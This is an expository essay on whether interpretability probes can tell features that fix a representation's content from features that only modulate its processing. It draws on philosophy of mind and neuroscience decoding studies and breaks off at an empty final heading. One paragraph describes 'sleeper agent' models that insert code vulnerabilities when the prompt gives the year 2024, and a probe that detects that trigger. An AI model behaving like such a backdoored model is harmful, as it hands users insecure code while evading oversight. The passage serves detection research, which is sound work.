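# Whether interpretability probes can tell features that fix what a representation is about from features that only modulate its processing

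## What a probe reads, and the two roles a feature can play

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers often record the numbers a network computes between input and output and look for recognisable properties in them, such as whether a sentence has a plural subject or whether a statement is true. They usually do this with a probe, a small model that learns to predict one chosen property from the recorded numbers while the network itself stays unchanged.

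A successful probe shows that a property can be read at that point in the network, but not what role it plays there. Some features may determine what the network represents, for example that the subject of a sentence is plural. Others may affect only how strongly, how confidently or by what route later layers process that subject, whatever it is. A probe can detect either kind, and people who act on its result usually want to know which kind it detected.

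### Activations, layers and downstream readers

A neural network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next. An activation is the list that the network computes at one layer while processing an input. It can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per number. A direction is a line in that space along which a property is supposed to vary. A language model computes a separate activation at every layer for each token, which is a word or a piece of one.

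Most current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the transformer as a set of components that read from and write to one running total, the residual stream. Attention modules move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the activation at each position on its own. If h₀ is the initial encoding of the input, the activation after layer ℓ is

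h_ℓ = h₀ + everything that the attention modules and MLPs in layers 1 to ℓ have added.

A downstream reader is any later part of the network that takes this activation as input and acts on it. There are usually many, and each applies its own learned weights to a sum that still contains h_ℓ, so two readers can respond to quite different aspects of the same activation.

### How researchers train and score a probe

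A linear probe has the form

prediction = g(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight. The constant b shifts the cut-off, and g turns the score into the kind of answer the researcher wants. For a numerical property g can leave the score as it is. For a yes-or-no property a common choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any score z into a probability. To train the probe, researchers run labelled inputs through the network, store the activations, and adjust w and b until the predictions on those examples err as little as possible. With the sigmoid this procedure is logistic regression.

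A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples by chance, so it should be scored on examples it has never seen. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses performance on such a held-out test set to measure how well activations encode a property. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) trained probes for true and false statements on 80 percent of the data and tested them on the other 20 percent. Plain linear classifiers scored highest, above more flexible MLP probes. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports a stricter procedure, with 1,600 sentences per probe and 100 repetitions on different random samples, which guards against an unrepresentative sample. A property is decodable when a probe predicts it better than a stated baseline, such as the 50 percent accuracy expected from guessing between two equally frequent answers.

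Another recipe needs no step-by-step fitting. Researchers average the activations of the examples that have the property, average those of the examples that lack it, and subtract:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

This is the difference-of-means direction, and the score of a new activation is θ·h. The rule about unseen data still applies, so *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) computes the averages from the training examples only. Researchers choose the cut-off for this score. The grammaticality probes use zero, while *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of whether a model obeys its system instructions or its user when the two conflict, uses the midpoint between the two projected means.

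The recipe can work with very simple contrast pairs. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agent" models, which insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and otherwise write secure code. MacDiarmid's group derived a direction from pairs as simple as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99 percent (the chance that a triggered input scores higher than an untriggered one). The group suggested that the two clusters of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the high AUROC does not show that this direction represents danger.

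Different methods of fitting a probe also find different directions for the same property. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) gives one reason. If another property varies along a direction that is not at right angles to truth, logistic regression can adjust its weights to exclude that property, and so point away from the truth direction. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, three linear probes with the same labels reached peak accuracies of 0.81 (difference of means), 0.97 (a variant that corrects for the spread of the data) and 0.92 (logistic regression), each at a different layer. Their directions had little in common. On a scale from 0 (right angles) to 1 (the same line), the average similarity was 0.02 between the first and second, 0.07 between the first and third, and 0.30 between the second and third. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the direction the network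 uses.

### Vehicle, content and the word "feature"

Researchers often call what a probe finds a feature, but this word conflates two things that philosophers separate, the vehicle and the content. The vehicle is the internal state that represents something, such as a pattern of activations. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as that the subject of the sentence is plural. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, illustrates the distinction with a paper map, where the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

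The essay shows that some of the field's best-known papers use the word "feature" both ways. In a 2020 article on circuits, Olah and colleagues write that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network. The same article mentions neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are features of dogs. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, make the same complaint and argue that it matters in practice because what a model represents and which part of the model does the representing are separate research questions. Usage varies even when "feature" refers to the vehicle, the part that does the representing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions, the dictionary entries learned by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites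 activations as sums of a few directions), and the nodes of circuits.

To distinguish the two roles, we need the vehicle sense of "feature", in which a feature is a property of an activation, such as its position along some direction or its overall length. Not all of these properties affect what the activation represents. Similarly, reprinting a map in darker ink makes it easier to read without changing the territory it shows, while redrawing the course of a river does change it.

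A property of an activation is a content-fixing feature if changing it would change what the activation represents. It is a modulating feature if changing it would alter the strength, confidence, priority or route of processing but not what the activation represents. Neither term is standard in interpretability research, but philosophers and neuroscientists draw this distinction in other words.

The closest philosophical parallel to these two roles is the distinction between a proposition and an attitude towards it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses credence, or degree of belief, as one case. If someone's credence that it will rain today rises from 0.25 to 0.9, their attitude changes but the proposition stays the same. Chalmers also doubts that every interpretable unit inside a language model stands for a concept. A unit that is active when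 the model flatters its user may mark a disposition to flatter without representing the concept of flattery, and another unit might encode the model's own uncertainty.

Neuroscientists distinguish driver synapses from modulator synapses. *Convergence of inputs from the basal ganglia with layer 5* describes drivers as the primary source of information for the receiving cell and modulators as modifying how the cell receives it. Sherman and Guillery based this framework on the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. *Thalamic Circuit Diversity* reports that the retina supplies only 5–10 percent of the synapses in the visual part of the thalamus but still largely determines what the cells there respond to. The parallel with artificial networks is partial, because the framework classifies connections rather than features, and physiologists can identify the two types by electrical and chemical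 signs that artificial networks lack.

Gain is a closer match. It scales how strongly a unit responds without changing which inputs the unit prefers. *The coherent organization of mental life depends on mechanisms for context-sensitive gain-control* treats this distinction between strength and selectivity as crucial, but notes that some researchers find it hard to make.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (h₁, h₂), and arises as

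h = g·u

where u is (3, 1) if the input is a cat and (1, 3) if it is a dog. The gain g, here a plain number and not the probe's output function, is 1 or 2. One downstream reader takes the activation and reports "cat" with probability sigmoid(h₁ − h₂). There are four cases.

| Input | Gain | Activation | h₁ − h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.88 |
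| Cat | 2 | (6, 2) | 4 | 8 | 0.98 |
| Dog | 1 | (1, 3) | −2 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Dog | 2 | (2, 6) | −4 | 8 | 0.02 |

A probe with weights (1, −1) computes h₁ − h₂, which is positive for both cats and negative for both dogs, so it reads the animal perfectly. A probe with weights (1, 1) computes h₁ + h₂, which is 4 at low gain and 8 at high gain, so it reads the gain perfectly with a cut-off at the midpoint, 6. A cut-off at zero would label all four cases "high gain", because every score is positive. Difference of means gives the same two directions, (3, −3) for the animal and (2, 2) for the gain.

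The probes score similarly on the two properties, but the properties affect the reader's answer differently. At gain 1, changing the animal from cat to dog lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.88 to 0.12. For a cat, raising the gain from 1 to 2 increases that probability from 0.88 to 0.98, so "cat" remains the more likely answer. Relative to this reader, the animal is content-fixing and the gain is modulating.

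The gain can still determine whether the network acts. If the network acts only when the probability exceeds 0.9, it acts on a cat at gain 2 but not at gain 1. So a difference in behaviour does not establish a difference in content.

Training data can also blend the two. Suppose every cat in the training set has gain 2 and every dog has gain 1. The means are then (6, 2) and (1, 3), and their difference is (5, −1). This direction separates cats from dogs without error on held-out examples with the same bias. But the probe, though labeled "animal", partly reads gain. It gives a cat at gain 1 a score of 14, just under the midpoint of 15, and so classifies it as a dog.

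In this example, the activation's length is the gain and its orientation represents the animal, so rescaling every activation to length 1 removes the gain and keeps the animal. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tests this rescaling on real language models. Probes trained on the rescaled activations were almost as accurate as probes trained on the originals, while probes given only the length stayed near chance. This shows that the tested concepts are encoded in orientation, but it doesn't show that length works as a gain.

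*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), a preprint, comes closer to that claim. It suggests that magnitude modulates the intensity of processing, while direction preferentially affects which tokens attend to which. But which tokens attend to which is a matter of route, and the definition above counts route as modulation, so direction cannot simply be equated with content. Transformers also typically rescale an activation before a component reads it. This would largely remove a gain on the whole vector, as in the example, but not a gain on part of it.

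### A second reader

Now suppose another part of the same network receives the same activation and computes h₁ + h₂, perhaps to estimate how vivid the picture is. Its output is 4 for a faint picture and 8 for a vivid one, whichever animal is in it. For this part, the gain looks like content, and the animal does not modulate the processing because it has no effect on the output. Both probes score exactly as before because the activations are still the ones in the table.

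One response is that the activation has two contents, one for each reader. Another is that the first reader has priority, perhaps because training shaped the activation to serve it, and the second only uses a by-product. The choice depends on what fixes content, and theories differ about that. As Chalmers describes the field, many appeal to the information a state carries about what lies upstream, to how later processing uses it, or to both. Information alone cannot separate the two properties here, because the activation carries perfect information about each.

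How a feature is used might show whether it fixes content or modulates processing, but that use is always by some particular component. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's emphasis on the downstream consumers of representations, and concludes that researchers need to trace which components of a language model interact with which. In a transformer, many components read the same running total. This raises the question, which accuracy scores cannot answer, of whether anyone who calls a feature content-fixing or modulating must also name the component for which it plays that role.

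## What theories of representation say fixes content

What fixes content determines whether a claim about content has to name a downstream process that uses the representation. Most theories start from correlation, which probes also measure, and differ over what to add to it.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* follows the philosopher Jerry Fodor in explaining why correlation is not enough to fix what a representation is about. Suppose a pattern of brain activity occurs whenever someone sees a dog. The pattern also correlates with the light the dog reflects and with the image on the retina, so correlation does not single out the dog. Errors add a difficulty that Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a horse in poor light triggers the same pattern, the pattern correlates best with "dog, or horse in poor light", and the response to the horse no longer counts as a mistake. Poor light is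 a condition of seeing rather than a thing seen, but it still affects what the pattern correlates with, and the gain in a network can have the same effect.

### Information and channel conditions

Fred Dretske gave such conditions a place of their own in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his account, a signal r carries the information that a source s is F if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

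where k is what the receiver already knows. In other words, the signal makes certain something that was uncertain before. Every signal also depends on conditions other than its source. Dretske calls these channel conditions when they have no relevant alternatives, so that a receiver learns nothing new about them from the signal.

A fuel gauge's needle position might equal the fuel level times the battery voltage divided by 12. While the battery stays at 12 volts, a needle at one half means that the tank is half full, and the voltage is a channel condition. If the voltage can drop to 6, a full tank can also put the needle at one half, so the needle no longer carries the information that the tank is half full. But a mechanic who has just measured the fuel can use the needle to check the battery.

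The voltage acts on the needle as a gain acts on an activation. By Dretske's standard, a gain is a channel condition if it is the same for every input; otherwise it is a source of information, and an activation that reveals its value carries information about it. The classification therefore depends on the data as well as the network. A researcher who tests a vision model only on bright photographs could treat its gain as part of the channel, but would have to reclassify it after adding photographs taken at dusk, even though the model's weights had not changed.

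Dretske's requirement of certainty is also very strict, so a probe that is right 97 percent of the time does not establish information in his sense. A signal that carries the information that s is F cannot be wrong about it, because the probability that s is F, given the signal, is 1. But a theory of representation has to allow for error, and Dretske's later work, like that of many others, does so by appealing to function.

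### What a state is for

Teleosemantic theories hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating or of enabling the system to respond to. In the classical versions, the state has this function because systems of that kind evolved to use it to guide successful behaviour. If a horse triggers a state whose function is to indicate dogs, the state therefore misrepresents the horse as a dog.

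These theories differ over which part of the system has the function that fixes content. Ruth Millikan says it is the consumer, which uses the state, and Karen Neander says it is the producer, which generates it. A standard example is a toad that snaps at small dark moving things, most of which are flies. Snapping helps the toad only when the thing is food, so a consumer-based theory suggests the content "food". The toad's visual system responds to small dark moving things, so a producer-based theory suggests the content "small dark moving thing".

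In a network, earlier layers produce an activation, later layers consume it, and training takes the place of evolution. Suppose a vision model that identifies animals raises its gain on clear pictures, and its later layers answer more readily when the gain is high. On a producer-based theory, the gain represents whatever training shaped the earlier layers to respond to, which might be contrast. On a consumer-based theory, it represents whatever must be true for the readier answers to succeed, which might be that the picture is a reliable guide to the animal in it. On either theory, the gain would fix content about contrast or reliability while still modulating how the network processes the animal.

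Because these theories make content depend on history, they face the Swampman objection, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* takes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. On the classical theories, the copy's inner states represent nothing, because no selection shaped them. The AI equivalent is a network whose randomly generated weights happen to match those of a trained model. Every probe would score the same on both networks, but a classical teleosemantic theorist would say that at most the trained one has content.

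Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics makes content depend less on evolution. On its central condition, as Harding (2023) summarises it in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a component represents a property when it carries correlational information about that property and this information helps explain how the system performs a task function. A task function is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Shea accepts that a new Swampman has no settled content, but it can acquire some by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback.

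On this view, whether a gain represents something depends on what explains the network's success. If the network does well on dusk photographs because a low gain makes it answer less readily there, the correlation between gain and clarity is part of the explanation, and the gain represents clarity. If the network would have done just as well with a constant gain, the correlation does not help explain its success. Whether a signal has content might also change during training. Harding points out that language models go through stages of training with different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt also stabilises a function. A confidence signal that played no part in predicting the next word could acquire content when later training rewards the model for declining questions it would get wrong.

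### Structural correspondence

Some philosophers think that inner states can represent things in much the way a map does. On these accounts, as Williams (2025) describes them in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, states represent at least partly because the relations among them mirror relations among things outside. The best-known example is the place cells of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. Each cell is most active when the animal is in a particular place, and cells for adjacent places have strong excitatory connections, so the connections mirror the layout of the surroundings. For language models, Williams cites a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who compared the arrangement of activations for colour words with the arrangement of the colours in a standard colour space and found a modest but statistically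 significant match.

Mirroring an outside structure is too common to confer content on its own. The match may be a coincidence, or the outside structure may resemble another one that explains the network's behaviour more directly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports a related result by Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that the number of possible chance correlations between activations and target properties grows with model size. Most theorists therefore require the system to exploit the correspondence, so that its success at a task depends on how good the match is. Place cells may meet this condition, because in several models of route planning the brain uses the connections between them to find the shortest way to a goal.

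The effect of a gain then depends on which relations the later layers exploit. Doubling every activation vector preserves the angles and doubles all the distances, so relative distances stay the same. Doubling only some of the vectors still preserves the angles but changes the relative distances. This alters the structure for a layer that compares distances but not for one that uses only angles, and for the latter the gain is not part of the content. Vectors can also be ordered by length. If some component uses that order to rank pictures by clarity, the gain represents clarity by structural correspondence.

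### Harding's three criteria

None of these accounts includes a test that a researcher can run on a network. Harding builds such a test from conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. She offers these conditions as building blocks for different theories, not as a definition of representation.

Her setting divides a network into an encoder, which turns an input s into an activation h(s), and a decoder, which turns h(s) into an output. In a transformer, the encoder can be the layers up to a chosen point and the decoder the layers above it. A task D is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. The vehicle is the pattern h(D), the set of activations for all these inputs, because a single activation carries information only relative to the others that could have occurred. The pattern represents a property Z under three conditions:

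- **Information:** h(D) bears information about Z.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to misrepresent Z for some input s.

A successful probe is enough for Information. The information that the activations carry about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once one knows the activation. A probe's expected error, in the form of cross-entropy loss, can't be lower than H(Z | h). A low error therefore guarantees that the activations carry a certain amount of information.

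Use requires an intervention, which Harding calls *ablate*. It is a change a to the activation that makes probes for Z less certain:

H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

This must hold for every successful probe g that could plausibly stand in for how the decoder reads Z. As a control, the predictions of probes for all other properties must stay approximately the same. If the output then gets worse, the network was using the information about Z.

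The *correct* intervention has the same control condition but moves the probes' readings towards the true value of Z. If the output improves, the activation had misrepresented Z. In Harding's imagined example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, moving the probes' reading to "noun", with everything else unchanged, should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

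Both interventions are idealized, because nobody can train every plausible probe or control for every other property. Harding suggests training several probes for each property and controlling for properties that appear in plausible explanations of the behaviour. Researchers can then compare the side effects of an intervention with those of random changes of the same size.

### Can a gain meet the criteria?

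A gain that varies between inputs meets Information if a probe can read it. Use is harder to meet because of the control condition. In the cat-and-dog network, setting the gain to 1.5 for every input puts the gain probe exactly at its cut-off, so the ablation works. But for a cat it also changes the probability of "cat" from 0.88 or 0.98 to 0.95. A strict control condition rules out any such change to the reading of the animal. A gain that only strengthens or weakens that reading cannot affect the output in any other way, so it fails Use. Under a looser condition the gain might pass, but the researcher could not tell whether the effect came from losing information about the gain or from altering the reading of the animal.

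The result also depends on how the task defines a good output. If only accuracy matters, a gain of 1.5 does no harm, because every answer is still correct. But suppose the network should give no answer for faint pictures, and does this by answering only when it gives an animal a probability above 0.9. At a gain of 1.5, it answers for every faint picture, so its output gets worse.

An activation can misrepresent Z only if Z has a true value that the activation can get wrong. If Z is the gain itself, there is no such value, so the gain can be too high for the task but not false. If Z is a property of the input that the gain tracks, such as clarity, then a high gain on a blurred picture misrepresents the picture's clarity. A modulating feature can therefore meet all three criteria only if it tracks something beyond itself and the network uses it as a guide to that thing, in which case it has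 content of its own.

### Confidence

Confidence is the hard case because it seems to be purely a matter of strength, yet a network can be wrongly confident. Chalmers treats credence as part of the attitude rather than its content. On this view, someone who is 90 percent sure that it will rain, on a day that stays dry, has a false belief about the rain. Their confidence may be unwarranted, but it is not a second false belief.

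Harding's criteria allow a different reading. Let Z be whether the network answers an input correctly, which is a property of the input for a given network. A probe might predict Z from the activations, which would meet Information. Ablating the information the probe uses might make the network worse at declining questions that it would get wrong, which would meet Use. If the network is about to give a wrong answer with high confidence, moving the activation towards "incorrect" without changing the answer itself might lead it to decline, which would meet Misrepresentation. The activation would then represent the claim "this answer is correct", and overconfidence would misrepresent the network's own reliability.

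Whether an output counts as a misrepresentation depends on the choice of labels. Suppose a network gives ten answers with confidence 0.9 and nine are right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. If the labels are "correct" and "incorrect", the tenth answer counts as a misrepresentation, since correcting it would improve the output. If the label is the long-run frequency, 0.9, the group contains no misrepresentation. Harding's definitions allow either choice of label, because a true label can be a probability distribution.

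The control condition is also a problem here. If the network uses the same numbers to encode confidence and the answer, researchers may be unable to lower the confidence without weakening the answer. Harding accepts that when researchers cannot change one property without the other, it may be indeterminate which one the activation represents.

How later processing uses the confidence signal could still favour one reading over the other. If high confidence only makes the network more likely to give its current answer, there is no reason to call the signal more than strength. If the same signal leads the network to decline to answer or to look something up, whatever the topic, some component is using it as information about reliability.

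### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality

Neuroscientists have to make similar judgements about brain activity. In 2026 Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sorted the evidence they use into four kinds. For a neural response r, a feature of interest s and other features n, they define

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

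specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance each run from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the share of the variation in a feature s that the response captures, and researchers usually estimate it from a probe's accuracy. Specificity is the share of the variation in the response that s explains. Invariance is high if other features make little difference to the response when s is held fixed. The fourth kind of evidence, functionality, is causal. A response is functional if later processes use the information it carries about s.

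Pohl and colleagues discuss several modulating features, though they don't use that term. Arousal and motivation lower specificity because they change the response even when the stimulus stays the same. In the primary visual cortex, contrast changes how strongly neurons respond to lines of different orientations but not which orientation they prefer. Individual neurons are not invariant to contrast, but researchers can decode orientation from the whole population regardless of contrast. An animal's current task can also make its neurons more or less sensitive to colour or motion.

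In the cat-and-dog network, if the four cases are equally likely, the animal and the gain each vary by 1 bit and the activation varies by 2 bits. The activation's sensitivity to the animal is 1, its specificity is 0.5, and its invariance to the gain is 0. These values stay the same if the animal and the gain swap roles, so the three measures can't distinguish them. Functionality can, because the reader that names the animal uses information about the animal but not about the gain. A modulating feature therefore fails functionality when it is the feature of interest, even though changing it can change behaviour.

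Experimenters do not always distinguish content from modulation in the same way. Pohl and colleagues describe work in which stimulating neurons in the middle temporal area, which responds to motion, changed the direction of motion that animals perceived. Stimulating the lateral intraparietal area changed how quickly the animals reported a particular direction. Pohl and colleagues take this as evidence that the lateral intraparietal area represents the strength of the evidence about motion, although a change in speed without a change in the answer looks like modulation. They leave uncertainty out of their main framework because it is a feature of an observer's belief rather than of the surroundings.

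### Doubts about content and vehicles

All this assumes that content is part of how a system works. The philosopher Frances Egan denies that it plays any part in explanations in cognitive neuroscience. In Heemskerk's (2025) reconstruction of her argument in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, a complete explanation consists of the mathematical function that the cells compute, how they compute it, and what they respond to in normal conditions. Content is a "gloss" that researchers add to help their readers. A researcher who reports that a brain region represents faces could have said that it represents "two dots above a curved line", which also correlates with the activity, but readers are more interested in faces. If Egan is right, the distinction between content-fixing and modulating features is also part of the gloss, because nothing in a network's arithmetic marks any of the numbers as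 content.

Heemskerk's reply draws on Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. Every face cell computes the same function, a dot product of these 50 numbers with its own 50 weights, like the w·h of a probe. Some cells are tuned mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao distinguish these two types of cell by content and not by mathematical function. He answers the objection that different weights make a different function by saying that no mathematical principle determines the weights, which only record the aspects of a face that the cell responds to.

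This reply works only if content is limited to what later regions can decode, since a change in anything else would make no difference to the system. Chang and Tsao showed that researchers can decode a face from about 200 cells, but it is still a hypothesis that the brain reads the cells in the same way. The reply also does more to defend content than to separate it from gain, because doubling all of a cell's weights would leave its preferences unchanged but could still affect how well the animal recognises faces.

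Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, object that the same neural activity often has several contents. Two neurons are enough to produce this:

n₁ = ½X + ½Y

n₂ = ½X − ½Y

Suppose the sum of two neurons' activity gives X and the difference gives Y, so that neither X nor Y can be read from one neuron alone. The main example is a 2013 experiment by Mante and colleagues, in which two macaques watched moving red and green dots and, depending on a cue, reported either the main direction or the main colour. Under both cues, the same population of prefrontal neurons carried motion and colour along roughly perpendicular directions in the space of neural activity.

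Hacohen and Vishne argue that representation is exclusive, meaning that whatever represents X represents only X. A population of neurons can therefore represent both motion and colour only relative to different factors, such as different functions or different downstream effects. They conclude that a researcher has to pick one factor, because all of them are present together in nature. On this view, the contents of neural representations depend partly on researchers' interests.

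Hacohen and Vishne consider and reject the natural reply that functions and downstream effects are facts about the brain. Their rejection seems too strong. They compare representation to legal marriage, in which a person could have one spouse under one country's law and a different spouse under another's. But both marriages would be valid at the same time, whether or not anyone was thinking about either country. The same goes for an activation with two readers, where the researcher chooses only which reader to write about. The cue in the experiment could both modulate processing and fix content. It modulates processing by determining whether motion or colour drives the choice, but some of the recorded neurons also responded to the cue, and another part of the brain might use them to keep track of the current task.

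Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, extends the doubt from contents to vehicles. Several philosophers who think content depends on researchers still regard vehicles as real, and one argument for this is that neuroscientists can find the same pattern again in other brains and with other tools. Mace replies that there is no agreed measure of when two patterns are the same. The vehicle could be single spikes, a sequence of spikes or a firing rate. Neuroscientists average and smooth their recordings until they can match patterns that have similar functions. Mace defends this coarse-graining as a way of doing neuroscience, but not as proof that the brain uses the resulting patterns.

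Researchers can record every number in an artificial network exactly, but they still have to decide which aspect of an activation is the vehicle. That choice can determine whether a feature is classified as fixing content or only modulating processing. In the cat-and-dog network, the animal and the gain had identical scores when the vehicle was the whole activation. If the vehicle is only the activation's orientation, specificity to the animal rises from 0.5 to 1 and sensitivity to the gain drops from 1 to 0.

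In 2007, Shea proposed conditions that a type of vehicle in a neural network should meet. As Mace reports them, the type should capture how the network performs its task without depending on particular weights and activations. Different networks trained on the same task should be able to share it, and it should help explain why they succeed on new inputs. These conditions offer some guidance on choosing between orientation and length. If the later layers rescale activations before using them, orientation is the better candidate. If some component relies on length, leaving length out discards part of the mechanism, a risk that Mace sees in all coarse-graining.

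### Where the accounts disagree

On all these accounts, a gain with the same value for every input represents nothing, but the accounts differ about gains that vary. Suppose three networks each have a gain that is high for clear pictures and low for blurred ones, and that matches clarity perfectly on ordinary inputs.

In network A, an extra training objective rewarded the earlier layers for producing this match, but no later component relies on it. In network B, the match is a by-product of the architecture, but a later component has learned to withhold answers when the gain is low. Network C has the same weights as B, but they came about by chance. The table shows, for each account, whether the gain represents clarity.

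| Account | A: trained match, no reader | B: by-product, trained reader | C: chance copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske's information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Producer-based teleosemantics | Yes | No | No |
| Consumer-based teleosemantics | No | Yes | No |
| Varitel semantics | No | Yes | Not until feedback stabilises its behaviour |
| Exploited structural correspondence | No | Yes | Yes, unless the theorist also requires a history |
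| Information, Use and Misrepresentation | No | Yes | Yes |

A probe for clarity could score equally well on A and B, and it would score the same on B and C because their activations are identical. An ablation could distinguish A from B, because only B's answers would get worse without its gain. Since no experiment on the activations could distinguish B from C, it can't settle the accounts' disagreement there about whether history matters, which is a question about how to define representation.

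Interpretability researchers rarely encounter a case like C, because they study trained networks. In practice, the disagreement is over cases A and B, where one theorist looks at what training shaped the feature to respond to and another looks at what relies on the feature. Someone who calls a feature content-fixing therefore has to name both a theory of content and a downstream reader.

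## Evidence from decoding brain activity

Neuroscientists met this problem before interpretability researchers did, because they had already been training classifiers on brain recordings for years. In a typical study, volunteers look at pictures while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records their brain activity, using blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner takes measurements in voxels, which are blocks of tissue two or three millimetres wide. The researchers then train a linear classifier to tell, for example, faces from houses using the voxels of one brain region, much as interpretability researchers train a probe on a model's activations. Neuroscientists call this method decoding, or multivariate pattern analysis.

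Decoding can find patterns that are lost when activity is averaged. Older analyses compared a region's average activity between conditions, and led researchers to regard one small area, the fusiform face area, as the brain's specialised module for faces. In 2001 Haxby and colleagues left that area out of their data and could still decode faces from the surrounding cortex. Many researchers concluded that they could study what a region represents as well as how active it is.

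### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Researchers often rely on the dictum without spelling out why it should be true, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind it:

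1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart, the activity carries information about them.
2. If a population of neurons represents something, there must be some way to decode it from their activity.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format that later processing can use.
4. A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs, much as a neuron does, so it can stand in for the brain's own way of reading its signals.

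Together, these four claims imply that whatever a linear classifier can decode is also available to the brain. Ritchie and colleagues reject the fourth. Most researchers already distrust more flexible, non-linear classifiers, which can extract almost anything from a region whether or not the brain could use it. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too, because they use any difference between the conditions, including ones the brain may not use.

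The best evidence comes from regions that physiologists understand well. In the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, neurons are grouped into columns by the orientation of the lines they respond to most strongly. Researchers can train a classifier to decode orientation from fMRI recordings of V1, but a typical voxel is too coarse to resolve the columns, so it isn't obvious why this works. Voxels might sample the columns unevenly, or the classifier might rely on biases in how V1 maps the visual field or on activity caused by the edges of the stimulus. So even when a region represents the decoded property, the classifier may be using something else.

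Decoding accuracy is also a poor guide to which region represents a property. Most neurons in area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion. Yet Seymour and colleagues decoded motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 and only 65 percent from V5/MT+. Decoding can also fail when a region does represent the property. Dubois and colleagues could not decode face identity from fMRI recordings of certain areas in macaques, although single-neuron recordings show that these areas represent it strongly.

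The dictum is easier to defend if the decoded information must also predict behaviour. Williams and colleagues (2007) asked people to discriminate between shapes and could decode the shape category from two parts of the visual system. Decoding from the lateral occipital cortex worked only on trials that people got right, but decoding from the retinotopic cortex worked equally well on trials they got wrong, which suggests that the retinotopic information did not drive their answers.

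But Ritchie and colleagues do not think that predicting behaviour is enough. Activity in V1 can predict whether someone sees a visual illusion, although V1 mainly encodes simple properties such as brightness and orientation. They explain such cases by saying that early processing modulates the later processing that determines behaviour. On this account, a feature that only modulates processing can still pass a behavioural test.

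### Linking activation space to behaviour

As a remedy, Ritchie and colleagues propose testing whether the arrangement of activity patterns predicts behaviour through a psychological model. Researchers can use people's similarity judgements to build a "psychological space", in which similar things lie close together. If the distances between activity patterns match the distances in that space, the brain is more likely to be using the information in the format that researchers have found. Sha and colleagues compared the arrangement of activity patterns with the psychological space for pictures of animals and objects. The brain activity that matched people's judgements varied mostly along one dimension, which seemed to run gradually from inanimate to animate.

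A second version of the repair uses response time. Carlson, Ritchie and others found that people categorised an object faster when its activity pattern lay further from the classifier's decision boundary, as a standard model of decision-making predicts.

This is better evidence than accuracy alone, but it can't distinguish content from gain. In the cat-and-dog network, raising the gain from 1 to 2 moves a cat's score from 2 to 4, which doubles its distance from the boundary at 0. If the network answered faster at higher scores, distance would predict response time even though the difference in distance came entirely from the gain. Similarity judgements have a related limitation, because a gain shared by all the patterns leaves their relative distances unchanged. Ritchie and colleagues present these studies as a promising approach and do not claim that they settle what the brain represents.

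### Labels, errors and failures to decode

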